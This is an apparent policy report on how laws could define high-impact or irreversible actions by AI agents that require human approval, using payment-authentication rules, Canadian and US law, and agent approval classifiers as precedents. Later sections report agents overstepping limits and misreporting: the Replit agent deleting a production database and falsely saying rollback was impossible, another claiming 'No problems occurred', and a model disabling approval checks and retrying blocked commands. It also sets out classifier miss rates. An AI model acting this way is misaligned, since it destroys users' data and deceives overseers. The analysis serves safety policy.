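A threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. The EU regulation exempts online payments of up to €30 from authentication, but only while the earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The bank needs to apply only one of these two limits. The exemption for contactless payments in shops has the same structure, with a ceiling of €50 per payment and a running limit of €150 or five payments.

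Suppose a thief with access to someone's account wants to take €3,000 and splits it into 100 payments of €30. Without a running limit, none of them would need authentication. Under the €100 limit, the first four go through, because the payments before the fourth total only €90. The payments before the fifth total €120, so the bank must authenticate it. If the owner refuses to approve it, the loss is €120. Under the five-payment limit, six payments go through, because only five came before the sixth, and the loss is €180.

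If the owner accepts every request, the thief gets the full €3,000 with 20 authentications under the first limit, and 80 of the 100 payments go out without any check. The limit interrupts a series of payments, so it works only if the owner notices that something is wrong. The regulation doesn't help much with this, because it requires the bank to show the payee and amount of the current €30 payment but not the total of the previous four. An approval screen for an agent should also show the running total.

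A law with a running limit must also specify which actions count toward the same total. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked the European Banking Authority, which drafts the technical payment rules, whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count together. If a law on agents left such questions open, a deployer could easily exploit the gap by claiming ten separate allowances for ten agents, or by starting a new session whenever the total came close to the limit.

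The EU method of resetting the total after each authentication would work badly at a busy company. Suppose the shop makes 100 supplier payments a day. Every fifth one exceeds $5,000 and goes to a clerk, and the others are $1,000 each. If each approval resets a running limit of $5,000, the smaller payments reach only $4,000 before the next reset. A fraudster could take $18,000 in four payments of $4,500, each made just after a large legitimate payment, and the clerk would see none of them. A monthly total for each payee would stop this at the second payment, when the total reached $9,000. The fraudster could respond by using four different accounts, so the shop would also need a rule for payees it has never paid before.

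Other harmful sequences would not show up in a running total. The shop's agent might save the customer list to a file, create a link to it and email the link to an outside address. Each step is routine, but together they disclose the whole list. The agent might also change a supplier's bank details in the shop's records and then pay the next invoice as usual. The payment would appear to go to the same supplier even if the new account belonged to someone else.

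Payment law partly addresses this problem by checking the steps that make a later theft possible. Under the 2018 regulation, a payer must authenticate when adding a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries. The compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, requires authentication for raising a spending limit and for changing a password or contact details online. None of these actions moves money. The equivalent for the shop would be to hold any change to a supplier's bank details. Such changes are rare and easy to define. This approach would not protect the customer list, because saving a file and creating a link are too common to hold every time.

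### The same action in different circumstances

Under the 2018 regulation, whether a €400 transfer needs authentication depends on who receives it and whether it repeats an earlier payment. The bank may skip the check if the payee is on the payer's trusted list, if the transfer goes to the payer's own account at the same bank, or if it repeats an earlier payment of the same amount to the same payee. A first transfer to a stranger normally needs the check. The trusted-payee exemption has no maximum, so the shop could send a trusted supplier $18,000 without authentication. The exemptions are optional, so a bank can still require authentication when one applies.

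A bank can also skip authentication for an online payment that its own software rates as low-risk. The software must find no sign of abnormal spending, an unusual device or location, or a known type of fraud. The size of payment a bank may exempt depends on its fraud rate. To exempt transfers of up to €500, a bank must keep fraud to no more than 0.005 per cent of the value of its transfers, or €5 in every €100,000. For transfers of up to €100, the limit is 0.015 per cent. A bank that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row loses the exemption for that range until its rate comes down.

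This is the most useful part of the precedent for agents, because the exemption depends on measured results and ends when they get worse. But harm from agents can be harder to measure than bank fraud, which customers report when their money disappears. The shop might never learn that its agent had emailed one customer's details to another, and its low rate of reported harm would then qualify it for an exemption it did not deserve.

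Banks also have the facts that separate a routine transfer from a dangerous one, such as the payer's history and who owns each account. An agent's instruction to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder contains temporary files or the only copy of last year's orders. A law could treat the two differently only if the deployer recorded in advance which data matters and where it is. The shop could do this for a few important databases. For emails, it would have to compare each recipient with the customer whose order the message discusses, which takes more work than checking an amount.

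If a clerk clicked "always allow" in March, under the 2018 regulation that covers a repeat payment in June only if the amount and payee stay the same. The new text would also allow recurring transfers of varying amounts at the payee's request. The payer would need an agreement with the payee that sets out how often payments occur, how much they are and when the amount can change, and would have to authenticate when setting it up. Clicking "always allow" would not be enough on its own because it specifies none of these terms.

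India's rules for recurring card payments consider both the amount and the type of payment. Cardholders authenticate when they set up a recurring payment, and later payments below a threshold go through without a further check. The Reserve Bank of India raised that threshold from ₹5,000 to ₹15,000 in June 2022. In December 2023 it raised the threshold to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills, which are often large but go to regulated companies that the customer already knows.

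### Narrow lists and broad standards

With a fixed rule, a company knows exactly what it has to do, but someone has to keep the rule up to date. The EU's €30 limit has not changed since the regulation appeared in 2018, although prices have risen considerably, so it exempts fewer purchases. Lists of action types go out of date faster than amounts, because new tools let agents take new kinds of action. Lists can also cover the wrong things from the start. The list in SB 1011, for example, covered automatic power switches that contain no AI.

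South Korea's experience shows the difficulty with a broad standard. To work out what counts as high-impact, a company there has to read the Act, any decree that adds areas and the science ministry's guidelines. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticised the Act before it took effect for "broad definitions" and "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. It called for the legislature to narrow the definition of an AI system. A law review article, *Challenges in Korea’s AI Framework Act* (2026), describes how the ministry used rulemaking to adjust the law, including the definition of high-impact AI, as controversy grew. A ministry can do this more quickly than a legislature, but companies have to plan before they know the outcome. They face the same uncertainty in China, where the Opinions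 don't define the boundaries between three kinds of decision.

The new EU payment regulation divides the definition between the law and a regulator. The law lists the main actions that need authentication and also covers any other remote action that "might imply a risk of payment fraud or other abuses". It keeps the rule that ties an approval to one amount and one payee. The European Banking Authority then drafts the exemptions. It may base them only on the risk of fraud, the payment's amount, how often it recurs, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer, so it cannot exempt a payment merely because the check is inconvenient. The authority must submit its draft within a year of the law's entry into force and review the rules regularly, which allows the thresholds to change without a new law.

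The regulation is not yet law, so the 2018 figures remain in force. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still has to vote on the text, and the chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting it unchanged. The text must then be signed and published. Member states will then have 21 months to apply the accompanying directive, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

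This division would suit a law on agents, but an AI regulator would lack the uniform data that the banking authority has. Every payment has an amount, a payer and a payee, and banks report fraud in a standard form. An agent's actions have no common unit, so a regulator would probably have to write separate rules and collect separate evidence for payments, messages, changes to data and other types of action.

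### The five definitions at the online shop

The number of approval requests each definition produces depends on what the agent does. Suppose its 10,000 actions, and the 20 harmful ones among them, divide as follows.

| Action | Per day | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stock records | 6,000 | 2 |
| Emails to customers | 3,000 | 8 |
| Refunds | 900 | 6 |
| Supplier payments | 100 | 4 |

Suppose also that 20 of the supplier payments are over $5,000, including two of the harmful ones, and that no refund is over $5,000. All the supplier payments are over $30, and so are 400 of the refunds, including five harmful ones. Customers' personal details appear in 600 of the emails, including all eight harmful ones.

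In this hypothetical example, the general standard is a rule that a regulator wrote after studying online shops. Its four triggers are a supplier payment above $5,000 (20 a day), a smaller payment to a new bank account (10 a day), a refund to a card other than the one the customer used (20 a day), and an email to an address that does not belong to the order it discusses (150 a day). In the example, 14 of the harmful actions set off one of these triggers.

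| Definition | Rule for the shop | Actions sent to a person | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Every payment, refund and email | 4,000 | 18 |
| Amount, high threshold | Payments and refunds above $5,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Amount, low threshold | Payments and refunds above $30 | 500 | 9 |
| Effect on a person | Emails that contain personal details | 600 | 8 |
| Sector | None, because retail is not a listed sector | 0 | 0 |
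| General standard | The regulator's four triggers | 200 | 14 |

These figures show which actions reach a person, who may still approve a harmful one. At one minute per request, reviewing the requests from the list of action types would take almost 67 hours a day, the work of more than eight full-time employees. Reviewing those from the $5,000 threshold would take 20 minutes. That threshold also has the highest share of harmful actions among its requests, one in ten, but it misses 18 of the 20 harmful actions. Neither threshold applies to emails, because an email has no dollar amount.

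The sector rule is the most sensitive to small changes in the facts. If the shop sold prescription medicines and the law covered every action by an agent in healthcare, all 10,000 actions would need approval, including the 6,000 changes to stock records.

The general standard does well here largely because harmful actions are assumed to look unusual. A fraudster who knew the triggers would try to avoid them, for instance by buying with a stolen card and having the refund paid back to that card. If the regulator had not yet written a rule, the shop would have to guess what "high-impact" meant. A cautious lawyer might advise it to hold all 4,000 payments, refunds and emails, while a bolder one might advise holding only the 20 largest payments.

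Combining definitions helps more than perfecting one of them. The $30 threshold and the rule on personal details cover different actions, so together they would send 1,100 actions to a person for approval, 17 of them harmful. The list of action types would send 18 harmful actions, but with about four times as many requests overall. The reduction in requests depends on software that can recognise personal details in an email before it is sent.

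## How could a law define an "irreversible" action?

Singapore's framework lists payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions as irreversible actions that should wait for a person's approval. These actions are irreversible in different ways, because "irreversible" has at least three meanings.

In one sense, an action is irreversible if nobody can restore the system to its earlier state, as when the shop's agent deletes the only copy of last year's orders. In another, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect on people. If the agent emails one customer's details to another, the shop can delete the message from its own records, but the recipient may already have read it. People also call an action irreversible if undoing it would be very slow or expensive. The shop's staff might be able to re-enter the deleted orders from printed invoices, but if that took two months, few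 people would call the deletion reversible.

If a statute left "irreversible" undefined, the shop could choose whichever meaning suited it. It could argue, for example, that a leak of customer data is reversible because the database is unchanged.

### A definition with a time and a cost

A more workable definition would classify an action as reversible if someone with the authority to restore the affected state can do so within time T and at a cost of no more than C, and as irreversible otherwise. A legislature or regulator would set T and C, and higher limits would make more actions count as reversible.

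The "affected state" must include more than the deployer's systems, or the shop's argument about the leak would succeed. It should include money in other people's accounts, what recipients have learned and the situation of anyone else the action affects. The requirement of authority rules out repairs that depend on someone else's goodwill. For example, the shop can ask a stranger to return a mistaken payment, but it can't take the money back itself.

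The time limit has to allow for noticing the mistake as well as repairing it. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a missing file on day 40, it can't restore the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents, mostly programming agents, misusing access to files. Where the reports showed when users became aware of the harm, 83 per cent noticed at once, 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent never did. The unnoticed cases mostly involved passwords and other credentials that an attacker had copied silently.

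The cost of undoing an action should include losses that build up before the repair, such as a day of missed sales, and losses to customers as well as to the deployer. Otherwise an action could look cheap to undo because somebody else pays for it.

The choice of limits would decide many real cases. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, recovery was easy in 31 per cent and took substantial effort in 29 per cent. In the other 40 per cent, the user permanently lost some or all of the data. Almost any limits would count the easy recoveries as reversible, and no limits would count the permanent losses that way, so T and C would mainly affect the 29 per cent that took substantial effort. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, since people have little reason to post about a mistake they fixed quickly.

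### Seven actions

Suppose a regulator sets T at 24 hours and C at $500.

| Action | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Reversible | A backup that takes three days to retrieve, or that the agent can also delete |
| Sending an email | Irreversible | A mail system that holds each message for a few minutes |
| Making a bank transfer | Irreversible | A right to recall the money without the recipient's consent |
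| Leaking customers' data | Irreversible | Nothing, although the shop can replace leaked passwords |
| Publishing a post | Irreversible once others have read or copied it | Removing the post before anyone sees it |
| Dismissing a worker | Irreversible, because the worker may refuse to return | An agreement to return with back pay |
| Changing an access right | Reversible | Someone using the access before an administrator removes it |

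Two of these results depend on what other people do after the action. An administrator can withdraw a mistaken access right in a minute, but an outsider who has already used it to copy the customer list will still have the copy. The approval gate has to classify the action before anyone knows whether this will happen. A law would therefore need to say how likely the bad outcome must be for an action to count as irreversible. One option is to treat granting an access right as irreversible whenever it opens confidential data to someone new, and as reversible otherwise.

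Under these limits, the shop agent's changes to stock records would count as reversible, and every email, refund and supplier payment would count as irreversible. The test would send a person the same 4,000 actions a day as a rule that lists those types of action, and it would treat a shipping notice like the disclosure of a customer's details. Reversibility therefore works better alongside a measure of harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that classifies each action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if wrong.

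### Canada's four levels

Canada already links reversibility to a human decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal institutions when they use software to make, or help make, an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit or permit. Each institution completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The directive's 2023 text described the levels as follows.

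| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | "reversible and brief" | None required |
| II | "likely reversible and short-term" | None required |
| III | "difficult to reverse", and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | "irreversible and perpetual" | A human makes the final decision |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the progression from reversible to irreversible and the human final decision at the top two levels. At those levels, it also required people to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. The current guide to the questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment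 tool* (28 May 2026), confirms that "Impact levels also vary based on the duration and reversibility of the decision" and that higher levels require more human involvement.

It would be useful for the definition to also cover how long an action's effects last, because they can continue after an official reverses the decision. If a department wrongly refuses someone a housing benefit, it can correct the refusal and pay the arrears, but by then the person may have lost their home. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that the questionnaire has separate questions on reversibility and duration. One offers four answers from "Reversible" to "Irreversible", and the next offers four on how long the effects could last, from brief to perpetual.

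But reversibility affects the result less than the four descriptions suggest. It is one of 65 risk questions, which are worth up to 169 points in total. The whole impact section, which also covers rights, health and economic interests, is worth at most 52 points, or 31 per cent. A human has to make the final decision only from Level III, which starts at 51 per cent. A system with the maximum impact score, including for irreversibility, would still need about 35 more points from other areas, such as the sensitivity of its data, to reach that level.

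A department can also lower its score by taking precautions. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. A system with 95 points, or 56 per cent, would then drop to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, and move from Level III to Level II. The precautions may well make mistakes rarer, but they don't make the decisions easier to reverse.

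The guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is correct. A department that doesn't know whether it can reverse a decision would presumably select "Reversible". An approval requirement for agents should instead treat an action as irreversible until the deployer has shown otherwise.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, describes the human final decision as mandatory at Levels III and IV, though it cites the 2023 text. It also suggests that the directive may cover an agent that delegates work or makes transactions. Even if it does, the directive applies only to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. An agent that deleted a department's archive would probably fall outside it. Like the American and Korean definitions of high-impact AI, the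 directive also classifies whole systems rather than single actions.

### Commitments and compensation in US law

Two older areas of American law use related tests. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources in their environmental impact statements for major projects. The US Forest Service gives the two adjectives different meanings. Mining a mineral deposit is irreversible because the deposit will not come back. Using a forest as a ski area is reversible because trees can grow there again, but the timber that the land would have produced in the meantime is irretrievable. For the shop, the equivalent of the lost timber is a day of sales lost while its website is down, which staff cannot recover by restoring the site.

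The word "commitments" also matters, because a commitment can come before any physical or financial change. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana. It found that selling a lease committed the land if the government had given up its absolute right to forbid any disturbance of the surface, even though nobody had started drilling. Where the government had kept that right, the sale did not yet commit the land. An agent can make the same kind of commitment. If it accepts a supplier's offer of 5,000 teapots, the shop may owe the price before any money has moved or any stock record has changed. A definition that covered only data and payments would miss the acceptance, which is when the shop lost its power to refuse.

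The other precedent comes from injunctions, which are court orders that require or forbid an action. To obtain a preliminary injunction before trial, an applicant generally has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later would not adequately repair. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that such harm must be likely, not merely possible. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), it held that a dismissed federal employee's lost income and damaged reputation did not ordinarily qualify, partly because the employee could receive back pay later.

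For an agent's actions, this test would give different results from the definition with a time limit. A court would usually treat an $18,000 payment to the wrong company as reparable, because the shop could sue for the money, and it would often treat a dismissal the same way. Under the definition with a time limit, neither is reversible within 24 hours. The injunction test is also hard to automate. A judge applies it to one dispute after hearing both sides, while the shop's software would have to apply it to 10,000 actions a day before they happen. But the requirement that harm be likely is worth adopting. Almost any email could cause permanent damage in some imaginable case, so a law that counted every remote possibility would classify nearly all emails as irreversible.

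### The Replit deletion

An agent can also be wrong about whether its action is reversible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) records Lemkin's account that the agent deleted a production database (the one in live use) despite being told not to change any code without permission.

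Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier saved version, would not work. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway and later wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune also reports that the data was recovered, but describes the recovery as manual.

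The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. This referred to the development environment, where programmers build and test, so it didn't clearly establish whether a production database could be restored. Still, it should have given the agent a reason to check. Vanlightly, in a post on what happens after agents make mistakes, notes that Lemkin got the data back by going against the agent's advice. A less persistent user might have given up and permanently lost data that could have been recovered.

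In this case the agent wrongly reported that its action was irreversible. For an approval rule, the opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly labels a deletion as reversible could carry it out without approval. The reports that Zhong and colleagues studied give little reason to trust such labels. Among the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. One false account included made-up recovery steps. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

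A law should therefore base the classification on evidence from outside the agent, such as a record that staff recently restored the same kind of data from a backup within the time limit. The record should also show that the agent cannot access the backup. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollbacks and an automatic separation between development and production databases. The separation is probably more valuable, because an agent that can reach only test data can destroy much less.

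### From measuring reversibility to building it

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, looked for ways to measure reversibility before agents could use office software. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots to perform a task and also to return to where they started. A robot abandoned a move if it seemed unlikely to get back. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. With a discount of 0.9 per step, for example, a situation scores 0.9 if it is one step away, about 0.35 if it is ten steps away, and zero if the agent can never reach it again. Reversibility is then a matter of degree, and a law could turn it into a yes-or-no test by setting a time limit.

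Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell which of two observations came first. If the order is always obvious, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. All three methods worked mainly in simulated worlds, and none could establish whether a stranger had read an email.

Recent work focuses more on making actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes, holding them in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so that the agent can inspect the effects of each command and return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, but the changes were still staged, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded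 as often as before, about 99 per cent of the time, and interrupted the user less.

Most programming agents show the user a command to approve, but a harmless-looking command to build a program can run hidden code that alters other files. With staging, the user instead sees the altered files before the changes become final. A law should treat accepting those changes as the action that needs approval, since the original files are intact until then. However, one acceptance could cover hundreds of changes, and a person could approve them with as little scrutiny as a single command.

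Staging cannot reverse a leak because, as Zhong and colleagues put it, a leaked credential "cannot be unread". Leaks made up 17 per cent of the harmful operations in the reports they analysed. YoloFS therefore controls access to sensitive files in advance and can ask the user before an agent reads one.

Many business actions take effect in other organisations' systems, where the shop can't stage them. Engineers can sometimes pair such an action with a second one that compensates for it. Huang and Zhou describe a design that splits a task into steps of this kind, so an agent can cancel a delivery it has booked if a later step fails. But compensation may not undo every effect of the original action. If the agent charges a customer twice and refunds the second charge three days later, the shop's accounts balance, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in between.

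### What the test rewards and what it misses

A law that required approval only for irreversible actions would give deployers a strong reason to build undo functions. At one minute per request, approving the shop's 900 daily refunds takes 15 hours of staff time, which the shop would save by making refunds reversible. Many ways of making actions reversible would help everyone, such as keeping better backups or holding emails briefly before sending them. An undo function also protects against mistakes that a tired approver would have missed.

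The shop could also make its refunds reversible at customers' expense, by replacing card refunds with store credit that it can cancel for 30 days. The refunds would then pass the test, but customers would have to wait a month to be sure of their money and could spend it only at the shop. A regulator could prevent this by counting the cost to customers towards C, and by refusing to recognise any undo function that works by withholding what the deployer owes.

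Undoing an action can also do damage. Replit's rollback, according to its documentation, discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's. If the shop restored its whole order database to the previous evening to repair one bad change, it would lose a day of orders. Any assessment of an undo has to count what it would destroy, and a large rollback may itself need a person's approval.

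Some seriously harmful actions would count as reversible even with careful limits. Suppose an agent wrongly freezes a customer's bank account on a Friday evening, and staff reopen it 20 hours later for less than $500. The bank would record the account as fully restored, although the customer may have spent the night stranded without money for a hotel. A lower T would classify this freeze as irreversible, along with many harmless actions. It would be better to require approval for freezing an account because of its impact, whether or not the bank can reverse it.

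Small reversible changes can add up to a large repair cost. If an agent corrupts 50,000 customer records and each costs $5 to repair, every change is below the $500 limit, but the total is $250,000. The limit should therefore apply to the combined cost of the changes an agent makes in the same task. But no limit on repair costs will catch a mistake that nobody notices. An agent may wrongly reject one job applicant in 20 for a year before the employer finds out. The employer could have reversed each rejection the same day, but after a year the applicants will have taken other jobs or given up.

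## Who decides which actions reach a person, and how accurately?

A legal definition of "high-impact" or "irreversible" has no effect at the online shop until a sorting step applies it to each of the agent's 10,000 daily actions. This step can rely on a label from the tool's maker, a fixed rule, the judgement of the model that runs the agent, or a classifier, which is a separate model that checks each action. Many products combine these methods. The choice matters to a legislator because it determines whether a software supplier, the deployer or the company that trained the model applies the law in practice.

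### Labels from the tool's maker

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, lets a tool's maker attach hints about what the tool does. The "destructive" hint indicates whether a tool may delete or overwrite things or can only add to them. If the maker leaves it blank, the application should assume the tool is destructive, unless another hint marks it as read-only. An application can use the hint to decide when to ask the user for approval, with almost no extra effort.

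Like the legal definitions that classify whole systems, the hint can't separate a tool's trivial uses from its serious ones. It can also mislead even when it is accurate, because a mail tool counts as non-destructive if sending an email only adds something, even when the email gives one customer's details to another. A separate hint covers tools that interact with outside systems, but it would apply to all 3,000 of the shop's daily emails.

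A tool's maker also has a reason to label it harmless, since customers may prefer tools that interrupt them less. Under the protocol's specification, applications should not rely on labels from a source they don't already trust. A law that let deployers rely on these labels would need to make someone responsible for wrong ones.

### Fixed rules

The approval gate that Huang and Zhou describe first applies deny rules, which block some actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. This order is sensible because an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person by default. Fixed rules are also easy to inspect, and an attacker can't get around them by persuasion.

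Rules about which actions need approval work well for a payment, which has an amount and a payee, but badly for computer commands, because a short command can start a program that does almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the allow rules that users of its programming agent had written by June 2026. About 5 per cent of users let the agent run any command without approval. Another 43 per cent had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", which allow nearly as much, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files.

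### The agent's own judgement

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and controlling a cursor. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. There were three levels of restriction:

- **Confirmation.** The model was to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.
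- **Supervised use.** On sensitive sites such as email services, "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Refusal.** The model was to decline some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and share trading.

OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Any step that selects actions for human approval could easily miss the reminder, because adding a calendar entry is normally trivial.

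With the safeguards, the model asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that needed it, across 607 test tasks, and refused 94 per cent of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. That estimate looks optimistic because, if the model asks 92 per cent of the time, users would have to notice almost every mistake in the requests they see.

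OpenAI has published similar figures since, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| System | Confirmations overall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
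| GPT-5.6 (three models), July 2026 | 93–94% | 98–100% | 98–99% |

The tests may have changed between releases, and OpenAI believes flaws in the test made the 91 per cent figure too low. Even so, the models almost always ask before the most obviously serious actions, and the overall rate has hardly changed in 18 months. If the shop had to get approval for all 4,000 of its daily payments, refunds and emails, a model that asked 94 per cent of the time would carry out 240 of them without asking.

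These rates don't count unnecessary questions. A model that asked before every action would score 100 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measured how often models caused bad outcomes. The tests placed each model in realistic office software with deliberately confusing instructions, first without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation and then with one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, the policy reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, because Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with. The policy reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but did not reduce data leaks.

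A model that decides when to ask for approval can also turn approval off or go ahead without it. In one simulated coding task, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests. OpenAI found that Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for the helper's individual actions, without asking first. Serious cases were rare, with 34 flagged in 54,218 simulated tasks. In a separate simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, built around difficult hacking exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated. This is another reason for the payment system itself to check for a valid approval.

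OpenAI lets developers who build on its models supply their own confirmation policy alongside OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. A deployer can so write the legal definition of a high-impact action into the instructions, but the model still has to interpret it correctly each time.

### A separate classifier

Claude Code, the programming agent that by default showed users each command for approval, now has an alternative called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, explains how it sorts actions:

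1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with narrow permissions the user has granted. Auto mode suspends known rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. The agent may edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers can review the changes and restore earlier versions.
3. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
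4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

The classifier checks each action against more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside or switching off logging. It then considers a short list of exceptions and what the user has asked for. A vague request doesn't count as permission for every action that might help fulfill it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), the agent isn't allowed to delete a whole batch from the shared server.

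The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This protects it from false assurances like the one in the OWASP deck, which persuaded a finance operator to approve a fraudulent payment. But it also lacks context. At the shop, a classifier built this way couldn't tell whether the agent had copied an account number from the supplier's real invoice or made it up.

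Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms, which are harmless actions it blocks, and its misses, which are dangerous actions it allows.

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from real behaviour. It is also the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, it could treat approval of one action as approval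 of a later, similar one.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that, on these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is good evidence that better information improves sorting, but the 7 per cent doesn't replace the earlier 17 per cent, because the attacks were artificial and Anthropic could prepare for some of them.

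Auto mode became the default on most individual and small-team plans in August 2026, after a study in which it blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. It only partly does the sorting that an approval law would involve, deciding which actions reach a person, because it usually sends a blocked action back to the agent with an explanation. The agent is then supposed to look for a safer method, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

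The agent may therefore get several tries before a person hears about any of them. If each try had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since similar actions tend to get the same answer. OpenAI tested what happened after Auto-review, a similar check in its programming agent Codex, blocked an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra never tried to get round it.

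### 218 requests a day

Suppose the shop installs a sorting step that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 18 of the day's 20 harmful actions and misses two. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,980 actions, or about 200. A person therefore receives about 218 requests a day, of which 18, or about one in 12, involve harmful actions.

The sorting step is not especially inaccurate. Harmless actions simply outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the requests. In general, if an agent takes *N* actions, of which *H* are harmful, and the sorting step has a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, then:

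requests = *cH* + *f*(*N* − *H*)

Raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would add only two requests a day at the shop, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 100. The approver's workload therefore depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The catch rate limits how much harm the approver can prevent.

The rates Anthropic measured for its two stages show how much the trade-off matters. Those rates come from programming and might be quite different at a shop. The table assumes that every flagged action goes to a person.

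| Sorting step | Requests per day | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
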